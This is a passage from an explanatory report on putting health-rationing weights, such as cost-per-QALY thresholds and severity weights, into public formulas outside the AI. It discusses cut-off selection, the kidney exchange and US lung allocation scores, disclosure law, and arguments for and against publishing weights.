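Current language models can call other software, so a hospital can use one without having it weigh patients against each other. The language model reads Farid's referral letter and fills in a form with fixed fields, such as age, diagnosis and test results. The hospital's software sends the form to the prediction model and the predictions to the calculator. The calculator returns the result with the parameters it used and the date of the rule, and the language model explains them in ordinary language. The form has no field for a weight or a threshold, so the language model cannot change either.

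If a value is missing, the calculator should return an error that names it. Yamin and colleagues found in tests that small language models are poor at detecting a missing cost, and the models may guess a value instead. The software should also print the calculator's result directly, next to the language model's explanation, because a model might describe a margin of 0.04 QALYs as a strong case for treatment.

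The test with an invented severity weight becomes simple here. If the hospital changes the weight from 1.2 to 1.4, Farid's result should rise to exactly 0.12, however anyone words the question.

The language model can still influence the result through how it reads the letter. If a doctor writes that Farid "struggles with stairs", the model has to record his mobility problems as slight, moderate or severe, and each answer leads to a different utility. It might read the same phrase differently for a retired judge and a retired cleaner. A tester can check for this by changing the occupation in the letter and seeing whether the model fills in the form the same way. Staff can also code a sample of letters themselves and compare their answers with the model's.

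### Choosing a cut-off by net monetary benefit

The public rule can also set the cut-off in software that only flags patients above a certain risk. The method uses net monetary benefit, which is net health benefit expressed in money:

net monetary benefit = (QALYs gained × λ) − extra cost

Take the £600 treatment from earlier, which adds 0.2 QALYs for people with a disease and costs people without it 0.01 QALYs. At £25,000 per QALY, treating someone with the disease is worth £5,000 − £600 = £4,400. Treating someone without it loses £250 + £600 = £850. Suppose 100 patients out of 1,000 have the disease, and the hospital tries three cut-offs on past records:

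| Cut-off | Treated, with the disease | Treated, without it | Net monetary benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80 | 270 | £122,500 |
| Middle | 60 | 108 | £172,200 |
| High | 40 | 36 | £145,400 |
| None (treat everyone) | 100 | 900 | −£325,000 |

The middle cut-off is best. Using Youden's index would lead to the low one, because it catches 80% of the sick and flags 30% of the healthy, a slightly wider gap than the middle cut-off's 60% and 12%. That choice would cost about £50,000 per 1,000 patients, equivalent to 2 QALYs, and would be right only if a QALY were worth more than about £46,000.

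If the model's probabilities are accurate, the formula given earlier should produce the same cut-off as searching through past results. The search also works when the probabilities are consistently too high or too low, provided future patients resemble past ones.

In *Integrating economic considerations into cutpoint selection may help align clinical decision support*, Parsons, Blythe and Cramb (2023) tested this approach in simulations of readmission to intensive care and falls on the ward. They compared it with methods that ignore the consequences of each kind of mistake. Their method often had the highest net monetary benefit, and it was best or close to best in the more realistic scenarios, where 2.5% of patients returned to intensive care or 3.6% fell and the model was only moderately good at distinguishing these patients from others. Errors in the predicted probabilities had little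 effect on its performance. The patients were simulated, so the results show that the method works when its estimates of cost and benefit are right.

Some models are not worth using even with a well-chosen cut-off. *predictNMB* (Parsons, Blythe and colleagues, 2023) is software that estimates a planned model's value before anyone builds it. In the paper's example, a model that predicts pressure injuries (bedsores) was worth using only if it was very good at distinguishing patients who would develop one from those who would not, and if about 5% of patients or fewer developed one. When injuries were more common, giving everyone the preventive care was better. The result also depends on the cost-effectiveness threshold. In a worked example by rOpenSci, which hosts the software, treating everyone produced more QALYs than treating nobody but was not cost-effective at $28,033 per QALY, while treating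 the patients chosen by the model was.

The same method can set limits for programs that don't use AI. *Optimizing age-based targeting in ice cleat distribution programs* uses it to find the minimum age at which a Swedish program should give people ice cleats to prevent falls, with a threshold of 500,000 kronor (about €45,000) per QALY.

A developer could also train the model on the public threshold from the start. Ordinary training rewards accurate probabilities for every patient, but a decision depends only on which side of the threshold a patient falls. In *Optimizing for the decision not the prediction*, Gorgels, Barreñada and colleagues (2026) trained models directly on net benefit, which weighs true cases caught against false alarms. Net benefit changes in jumps as patients cross the threshold, which makes it hard to train on, so they replaced the jumps with a smooth curve and gradually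 steepened it during training.

The new training did not help much. Across 72 combinations of dataset and cut-off, it raised the average score for logistic regression, the simplest type of model tested, from 0.567 to 0.577. The average for a more flexible type fell from 0.592 to 0.563, and the best type scored about 0.67 with or without the new training. None of the average gains was statistically clear. In data on heart disease from 3,781 people, the new training brought no consistent improvement at any of three cut-offs. A hospital therefore loses little by training its model only to predict, and it can keep that model when the cut-off changes.

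The predictions have to be accurate near the cut-off. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) warns that errors there can make using a model worse than a simple policy such as treating everyone or nobody.

### Weights chosen with the public

A hospital that wants to count factors other than severity needs a way to set their weights. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) describes the whole process for one rationing algorithm, from asking the public to simulating the results. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors. An algorithm finds the set of swaps that gives the most people a kidney, and often several sets tie.

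The researchers first asked 100 Americans recruited online which facts about patients a kidney policy should consider and which it should ignore. Respondents named age 80 times as something to consider and 10 times as something to ignore, compared with 53 and 5 for habits such as diet and drug use, and 44 and 9 for general health. Having dependants came fourth, well behind these, so the team used only the first three. Another 289 people then chose between the eight invented patients that Dickerson and colleagues later showed to language models.

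A standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, turned these choices into a score for each patient:

chance of choosing patient i over patient j = score of i ÷ (score of i + score of j)

The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank got a score of 1, and an otherwise identical patient with skin cancer in remission got 0.24. The 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in remission got 0.003. A score of 0.24 means about four people in five would choose the healthy 30-year-old over the otherwise identical patient with skin cancer in remission. The scores, like GPT-5's rates of choosing between equal patients, are not equity weights. Freedman and colleagues used them only to break ties, so the scores could not reduce the number of transplants.

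They simulated five years of matching 20 times. Without the scores, each type of patient had about a 62% chance of a match. With them, the top type got a match nearly twice as often as the bottom type, while the overall rate stayed at about 62%. Almost all of the change was among pairs with hard-to-match blood types, because the others usually found a kidney anyway. When the team replaced the scores with nearly equal ones in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993, the results hardly changed.

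That last result comes from using the scores only as a tie-breaker, whereas in a formula like Farid's, the size of a weight matters a great deal. The experiment is a good model for choosing which factors to count and leaving out those that people reject, such as race, but it is much less helpful for deciding how much each factor should count against QALYs. Freedman and colleagues also advise against using their numbers in a real exchange, which would need more detailed patient descriptions and the views of patients, donors and doctors.

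### The American lung score and its correction

The US transplant network, OPTN, has put published weights into use. Since 9 March 2023 it has ranked people waiting for lungs by a score out of 100:

| Factor | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Expected survival on the waiting list, over one year | 25 |
| Expected survival after a transplant, over five years | 25 |
| Being under 18 | 20 |
| Blood type, height, and antibodies that rule out donors | 5 each |
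| Having once been a living organ donor | 5 |
| Travel cost and distance | 5 each |

*Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021) describes how a committee reached these numbers. Analysts first worked out the weights implied by the old rules, which offered lungs to nearby patients before ranking anyone by need. Distance accounted for 81% of an adult's priority, and medical need and benefit for only 10%. The committee then invited the public to compare the factors in pairs, and 196 people took part. They ranked children, survival and hard-to-match patients near the top, and most ranked efficiency low. Simulations showed what different weights would do, and the committee chose the final weights.

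The old formula had counted survival on the waiting list twice as heavily as survival after a transplant. Most participants wanted the two to count equally, and the simulations suggested that equal weights would save the most lives. Some people objected that doctors can predict survival after a transplant less precisely than survival on the waiting list. The committee kept the equal weights, arguing that a less certain benefit still matters. Because the weights were public, critics could object to a specific one and the committee could answer that objection.

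However, the simulations wrongly let patients with blood type O receive lungs from any donor, and so predicted that they would do well under the new score. Type O patients can normally take lungs only from type O donors, while patients of any blood type can take type O lungs. *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (Swanner, 2023) reports that in the first three months under the new score, transplants for type O patients fell from 308 to 276, while transplants rose for every other blood type. Type O patients' share of all transplants dropped from 46% to 35%, although they made up about half of the people waiting.

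The published weight of 5 had also given a false impression. The points for blood type depended on a steep curve:

points = 5 × (100^x − 1) ÷ 99

Here x is the share of donors a patient cannot use. Type O is the hardest blood type to match, and its x is 0.5, so no patient could get more than 0.455 of the 5 points for blood type. The committee rescaled the curve so that type O received the full 5 points, type B 2.24 and type A 0.30. The OPTN held a two-week public consultation, its board approved the change on 22 September, and the new points took effect five days later (OPTN, 2023).

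Lyden, Valapour and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type*, compared the periods before and after the change. The transplant rate for type O patients rose by 29%, though it remained the lowest of any blood type. They estimate that if the new points had applied from the start, type O patients would have had about 58 more transplants and five fewer deaths, while type A patients would have had about 49 fewer transplants and four more deaths. Total deaths would have stayed at about 105. The correction made access fairer, and it took less than seven months from launch, compared with almost three years for the update to the UK's liver score.

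### Writing the rule down or learning it from choices

A developer could instead train a model on people's decisions so that it learns how much weight to give each factor. Fine-tuning language models on choices about who should get a kidney brought their answers closer to those of the people surveyed, but this approach needs many varied decisions from people with the authority to set priorities. The model also has to apply what it learned to cases unlike any in the data. Freedman and colleagues point out that people contradict each other and themselves, and show biases they would not want a machine to copy. A model trained this way also cannot give a patient a reason that anybody can check.

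Many moral principles are too vague to program as written rules. "Minimise harm", for example, gives no way to compare a death with ten years of pain. NICE's severity rule is precise enough because it consists of numbers, but a hospital's promise to "consider social circumstances" is not.

The difference is clearest when the rule changes. If the hospital had kept its threshold at £20,000, Farid's result would have been 0.48 − 0.55 = −0.07, and the system would have recommended against a place. Moving to £25,000 means editing one number and rerunning the tests. A trained model would need new examples, but no past decisions would reflect a threshold ministers had only just announced. The developer could create examples by applying the new formula to invented patients, but training a model to imitate a formula the developer already has only adds a chance of error.

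Before anyone writes the rule, people's choices are still useful for finding out which considerations matter to them. Valapour et al. describe the lung score as modular, so that OPTN can adjust one factor as the transplant community's values change without changing the others.

### Objections to the design

Moving values out of the AI doesn't remove them from its predictions. The five-year limit in the UK's liver score was part of a survival forecast, and a model that predicts cost instead of need would corrupt any formula that used it. Missing data can have the same effect. About 80% of the patients in Lyden and colleagues' study had no recorded value for antibodies that rule out donors. The researchers counted these blanks as zero, because a blank means the hospital reported no such antibodies. That is probably right for most patients, but a patient whose hospital hadn't tested for the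 antibodies would also be counted as zero.

Small errors matter most when the margin is narrow. If the AI underestimated gains by 10% for people with few medical records, Farid's predicted gain would fall from 0.4 to 0.36 QALYs and he would lose his place. The hospital can check predictions separately for each group, publish which outcome and period they cover, and refuse to treat a blank as a zero without a stated reason. These checks catch many errors, but the objection still holds for predictions that outcomes cannot test, because nobody observes how long a treated patient would have lived without treatment.

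A second complaint is that good committees weigh things that have no number, as NICE's do with health inequalities. *Using machine learning to guide targeted and locally-tailored empiric antibiotic prescribing*, which chose a cut-off for a children's hospital in Cambodia, found the future cost of antibiotic resistance too difficult to quantify. Committees can sometimes put a number on things that seem unsuited to one, as the lung committee did when it gave past organ donors 5 points out of 100. When they can't, the calculator can show how much the unmeasured consideration would have to be worth to change the decision. If a patient's result is −0.05 QALYs, the committee can ask whether keeping her well enough to care for her son is worth more than that, and record its answer. This works for committees with time to deliberate, but a busy clinic will probably follow the number, and considerations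 without one will count for less than they should.

Doctors also see patients whose needs the formula doesn't capture. The American lung system lets transplant programmes request exceptions to the score. After the blood type correction, UNOS's *Implementation notice* advised programmes to review their existing exceptions and withdraw any that patients no longer needed. A hospital can copy this by letting doctors overrule the calculator if they give a reason, and by reviewing the reasons regularly. Repeated exceptions of a similar kind may reveal a fault in the rule, but exceptions can also hide a fault by making up for it. Lyden and colleagues repeated their analysis using only the first four months of each period, partly because doctors might have started requesting exceptions for type O patients once the error was known. Exceptions also favour patients with persistent doctors, so the hospital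 needs to record who gets them. With those records, the problem of patients who don't fit the formula is a reason to design the exceptions process carefully, and only slightly weakens the case for a written rule.

The most serious objection is that people trust recommendations too much. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to 46%. The evidence on whether explanations help is discouraging, although a readable calculation ought to help because it shows doctors where each number came from. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, also in 2023, gave 457 American clinicians cases of respiratory failure. Advice from a deliberately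 biased model cut their diagnostic accuracy from 73% to about 62%, and showing them which parts of an X-ray the model had relied on did not significantly reduce the drop.

Both studies were about diagnosis, where a doctor may later learn the right answer. A doctor who wrongly refuses someone a place in rehabilitation may never find out, so over-reliance could be harder to correct in rationing. Staff may also rely on the system too little. The predictNMB software assumes that they follow every recommendation, but if they ignored half of the alerts at random, the middle cut-off above would produce about £86,000 of benefit instead of £172,200.

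A hospital can ask doctors to record their own view before they see the system's recommendation, and can withhold that recommendation when the margin is small. The system would then show Farid's result of 0.04 QALYs as too close to call, and would list the predictions that decide it first for the doctor to check. These measures are sensible, but no trial seems to have tested them on rationing decisions.

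## Who may set, see and challenge the weights

A hospital that keeps its weights in a readable formula, like the one that scored Farid, still has to decide who may edit the formula and who may read it. Authority over a system's weights includes the power to set them, change them, inspect them and appeal against their effect on a patient. Who holds each power currently depends mostly on who supplies the system.

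| Power | A company supplies the system | A public body runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Set the weights | The company's developers, though the hospital sometimes picks the cut-off | A named committee or board |
| Change them | The company, in any new release | The same committee, though a software team can do it by accident |
| Inspect them | The company, and the hospital if its contract allows | Anyone, as far as the body publishes them |
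| Appeal against their effect | Doctors, by overruling the advice, and patients, by complaining to the hospital | The same people, plus anyone who answers a consultation on the rule |

Companies rarely set a weight on purpose. With the American algorithm that predicted cost instead of need, the developer chose the outcome to predict and the hospital applied a cut-off to the scores, but neither had decided that a Black patient's illness should count for less. Public bodies usually know who is meant to decide, but in September 2019 a software release still altered the UK's liver allocation scheme for eight days without any committee's approval.

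Medicare's pilot of AI review in six American states mixes the two columns, because a public agency hired six companies and pays them partly out of the savings from refusing care. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes records from the pilot that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. In the first three months, the agency sent four of the six companies compliance demands over problems including late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials, without telling the public. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinician review. If clinicians overturned none of the AI's approvals, they approved about 58% of the requests it had not. This is not an error rate, since a cautious system might deliberately leave doubtful cases to people. But patients could not see how often review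 changed the answer, as the agency could, until the lawsuit produced the records.

Patients can often appeal a decision but can seldom challenge the weight used to reach it. The Seattle man who was refused a steroid injection under the same pilot could hardly have disputed a cut-off he didn't know existed.

### What the law makes people disclose

None of the main legal and official duties requires anyone to publish the rate at which a system trades one patient's health against another's.

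| Duty | Position on 5 December 2026 | Who learns what | Does it cover trade-offs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Applies from 2 December 2027 | Regulators can see the design file, and hospitals get accuracy and known risks | Partly, and only for regulators |
| US civil rights rule on decision tools | In force | Nobody has to publish anything | No |
| US "model card" rule | Ends on 28 December 2026 | Users can see 31 facts about a predictive tool | No |
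| UK algorithmic transparency standard | In force for central government | The public can read a record of each tool | It has no field for them |
| NICE's position on AI in evidence | In force as guidance | NICE learns how a company used AI | Only through the economic model |

The EU AI Act classifies a system as high-risk if a public authority, or someone acting for one, uses it to evaluate people's eligibility for essential public services, including health care. Systems that triage emergency patients are also high-risk. Software that orders a queue for planned surgery is harder to classify, because everyone in the queue is already eligible and none are emergency patients.

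The duties on high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026 but have been delayed. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The National Law Review puts medical devices in the later group. One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

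Once the duties apply, the developer's technical file must state what the system is designed to optimise for and how relevant its parameters are. This is the closest any of these rules comes to requiring the developer to state the weights. The file must also explain trade-offs, but only those the developer made to meet the Act's technical requirements, such as accuracy and robustness. Regulators can demand the file, while the hospital gets instructions that cover accuracy, foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups.

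Patients get a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but it is unclear when they can start using it. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, and the right is in a different chapter. However, the right applies only to systems on the high-risk list, and the rules for classifying those systems have been postponed.

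Under the Act, a hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system also takes on the developer's legal duties. A change can count as substantial if the developer's original assessment did not plan for it. Developers should therefore list the cost-effectiveness threshold as an adjustable setting from the start. Otherwise, a hospital that updates the threshold to follow a new public rule could become legally responsible for the whole product.

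In the United States, the civil rights rule under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act covers "patient care decision support tools". eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024) defines these broadly enough to include a paper flowchart. HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025) confirms that the rule covers software for allocating resources, and gives the example of a crisis triage flowchart that screens out disabled people without assessing them individually. Hospitals must make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use race, sex, age or similar traits as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. They are encouraged but not required to ask the vendor what the inputs are, audit the tool, let staff override it and tell patients about it.

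The same letter says that age is more likely than race to have a clinical purpose and may need less mitigation. An American score with the five-year limit of the UK's liver score might therefore attract little attention. McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* says that the rule covers tools that determine eligibility but not those for patient scheduling, so a hospital could argue that software that sets the order of its operating list is not covered. More fundamentally, the rule concerns whether a protected group fares worse, so a system that gave severely ill patients' QALYs a weight of 5 would not obviously break it.

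In October 2025 a court struck down the parts of the rule about gender identity, and the health department's notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the rest remains in force. How firmly the department will enforce it is uncertain. The American College of Radiology reported in 2025 that the department had removed several online compliance resources and that its intentions had become less clear.

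The other American rule is about to end. Since January 2025, certified health record software that offers a predictive tool has had to show users a "model card" of 31 facts about the tool, including who paid for it, what data it learned from and how well it performs. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls this the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in such records. *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a final rule from ONC, the federal office for health software, repeals it. ONC had proposed to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria and removed only 14, but it kept its plan to drop the model card requirement. It argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards and that compliance discouraged investment. A large majority of commenters opposed the change. Some pointed out that the cards were really read by the hospital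 staff who buy software and check its safety.

Those facts did not include the weights, but they helped people infer them. A buyer who read that a tool's output was predicted cost could have spotted the flaw that Obermeyer and colleagues found. Developers will also no longer have a federal duty to manage the risks of these tools. That duty included monitoring for drift, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to require the 31 facts in their purchase contracts and to ask for them again at every update. A hospital could also ask for the ratio of benefit to harm behind each cut-off, which was never on the federal list.

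The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central government departments, and the attached public bodies that serve the public directly, to publish a record of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about people. The record names the tool's owner, describes how staff use it and how people can appeal, and gives the model's version, inputs and performance. An official can complete the record without disclosing any of the tool's trade-offs. The standard is optional for NHS hospital trusts, so the tools that order local waiting lists can go unrecorded.

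NICE's 2024 position statement on AI in evidence asks companies to use AI only where it adds demonstrable value, to declare it, to explain how people checked it and to remain accountable for the result. These requests concern validity, bias and openness about method. NICE has less need to ask about weights, because its own manual fixes the threshold, the severity modifier and the discount rate. Companies must also submit a working copy of their economic model, and reviewers can change any number in it. These rules leave a gap for numbers that look like evidence, such as the three inputs that ChatGPT estimated for the venlafaxine model. A useful declaration would list every input that a language model estimated.

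### A minimum public record

Without waiting for the law, a hospital could publish one page for each system, listing the parameters, their source, the version, the date of approval, the last audit result and the permitted overrides. The table shows that page filled in for Farid's invented rehabilitation service and for the UK's liver scheme, whose monitoring reports are public.

| Entry | Rehabilitation service (invented) | National Liver Offering Scheme |
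|---|---|---|
| Parameters | £25,000 per QALY, severity weights of 1, 1.2 and 1.7, equity weight of 1, 3.5% discount rate | Days of life gained within five years, from 22 facts about patient and donor |
| Source | NICE's severity table and a board paper with reasons | Past survival records and the advisory group's judgement |
| Version | Formula 2.1, prediction model 4.0 | Estimates of October 2022, altered in May 2023 |
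| Approval | Board, 14 September 2026 | Liver Advisory Group and its monitoring committee |
| Last audit | Severity weight of 1.19 (95% interval 1.12 to 1.26) against a target of 1.2 | Deaths on the list and survival, up to September 2025 |
| Overrides | Doctors may overrule with a written reason, and did in 31 of 400 cases | Emergency patients and some children come first, and doctors may decline a liver |

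The liver scheme can fill in every line, which few commercial products could do, but two of its entries are weak. The source entry does not explain the May 2023 change that set the weight for being in hospital to zero. For the five-year limit, an accurate source entry would have read "longer records not readily available". Readers in 2018 would then have known that nobody had decided that later years of life don't matter. A patient group had raised the problem in 2015, so the entry should also record serious objections and the reply to each.

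The audit entry reports results for the whole scheme, which can stay steady while priorities change. If it had also reported the median score of equally ill patients in each age group, it would have shown the age effect that the Edinburgh researchers found. NHS Blood and Transplant already has the data to calculate these medians every year.

Parameters can also mislead on their own, as the 5 points for blood type in the American lung score did. Each parameter should come with a worked example of how it affects a typical patient.

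If a company will not reveal its weights, the hospital can publish the weights implied by the software's cut-off. For the £600 treatment in earlier examples, a cut-off of 0.10 implies £54,500 per QALY. The hospital can publish that figure, and the estimates of benefit and harm used to calculate it, without seeing the company's code.

### The case for keeping weights private

Publishing a weight makes it easier to exploit, especially if it jumps at a threshold. Amara, an invented patient used to explain NICE's severity modifier, is half a QALY short of the next band. A doctor who knows this could raise her weight from 1.2 to 1.7 by describing her as slightly sicker. This kind of behaviour may partly explain the rise in heart pump use after the American transplant rule of 2018.

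Keeping the weights secret is a poor defence against gaming, though, because doctors who refer patients every week learn what moves patients up the list, and only their own patients benefit. Publishing a boundary also lets outsiders count the patients just above and just below it, and an unexplained cluster is good evidence of gaming. A hospital can reduce the problem by relying on measures that staff can't easily influence, such as blood results, and by publishing the weights while keeping the details of its fraud checks private.

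Companies object that disclosure would give away trade secrets. This is a reasonable objection to disclosing the prediction model, because they sell accurate forecasts, but a much weaker one to disclosing the weights, which the public ought to set in a rationing system. Drug companies already show NICE their models and confidential prices, and NICE removes the confidential parts from what it publishes. In a February 2025 case about credit scoring, the EU's highest court held that people are entitled to an explanation of how an automated decision used their data. It suggested that this might be done by showing how different data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation. Hospitals could adopt a similar arrangement,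 in which the auditor sees the model and the public sees the weights. They would need to agree on this with the company before signing a contract, which might otherwise forbid them to publish test results.

The hardest objection to answer is that openness can destroy a good compromise. In *Tragic Choices* (1978), the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt argued that societies often disguise how they share out scarce life-saving goods, because choosing openly would damage values such as the belief that life has no price. People in NICE's 2025 public dialogue became more hesitant about the severity modifier once they learned who loses out because of it. Most of them also opposed extra weight for disadvantaged groups, so a hospital that quietly gave poor patients a weight of 1.25 might have to drop it if the weight were published.

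Some compromises survive publication, as the American lung committee's equal weights for survival before and after a transplant did. Committees can still bargain in private, since Daniels and Sabin's publicity condition requires them to publish their decisions and reasons, not transcripts. The hospital that gave its poorer patients a weight of 1.25 could argue for it in public and might lose, which would hurt those patients. But the secrecy that protected their extra weight would also hide a weight of 0.79, roughly what the cost-prediction algorithm gave Black patients' illnesses, and patients could not find out which weight they had.
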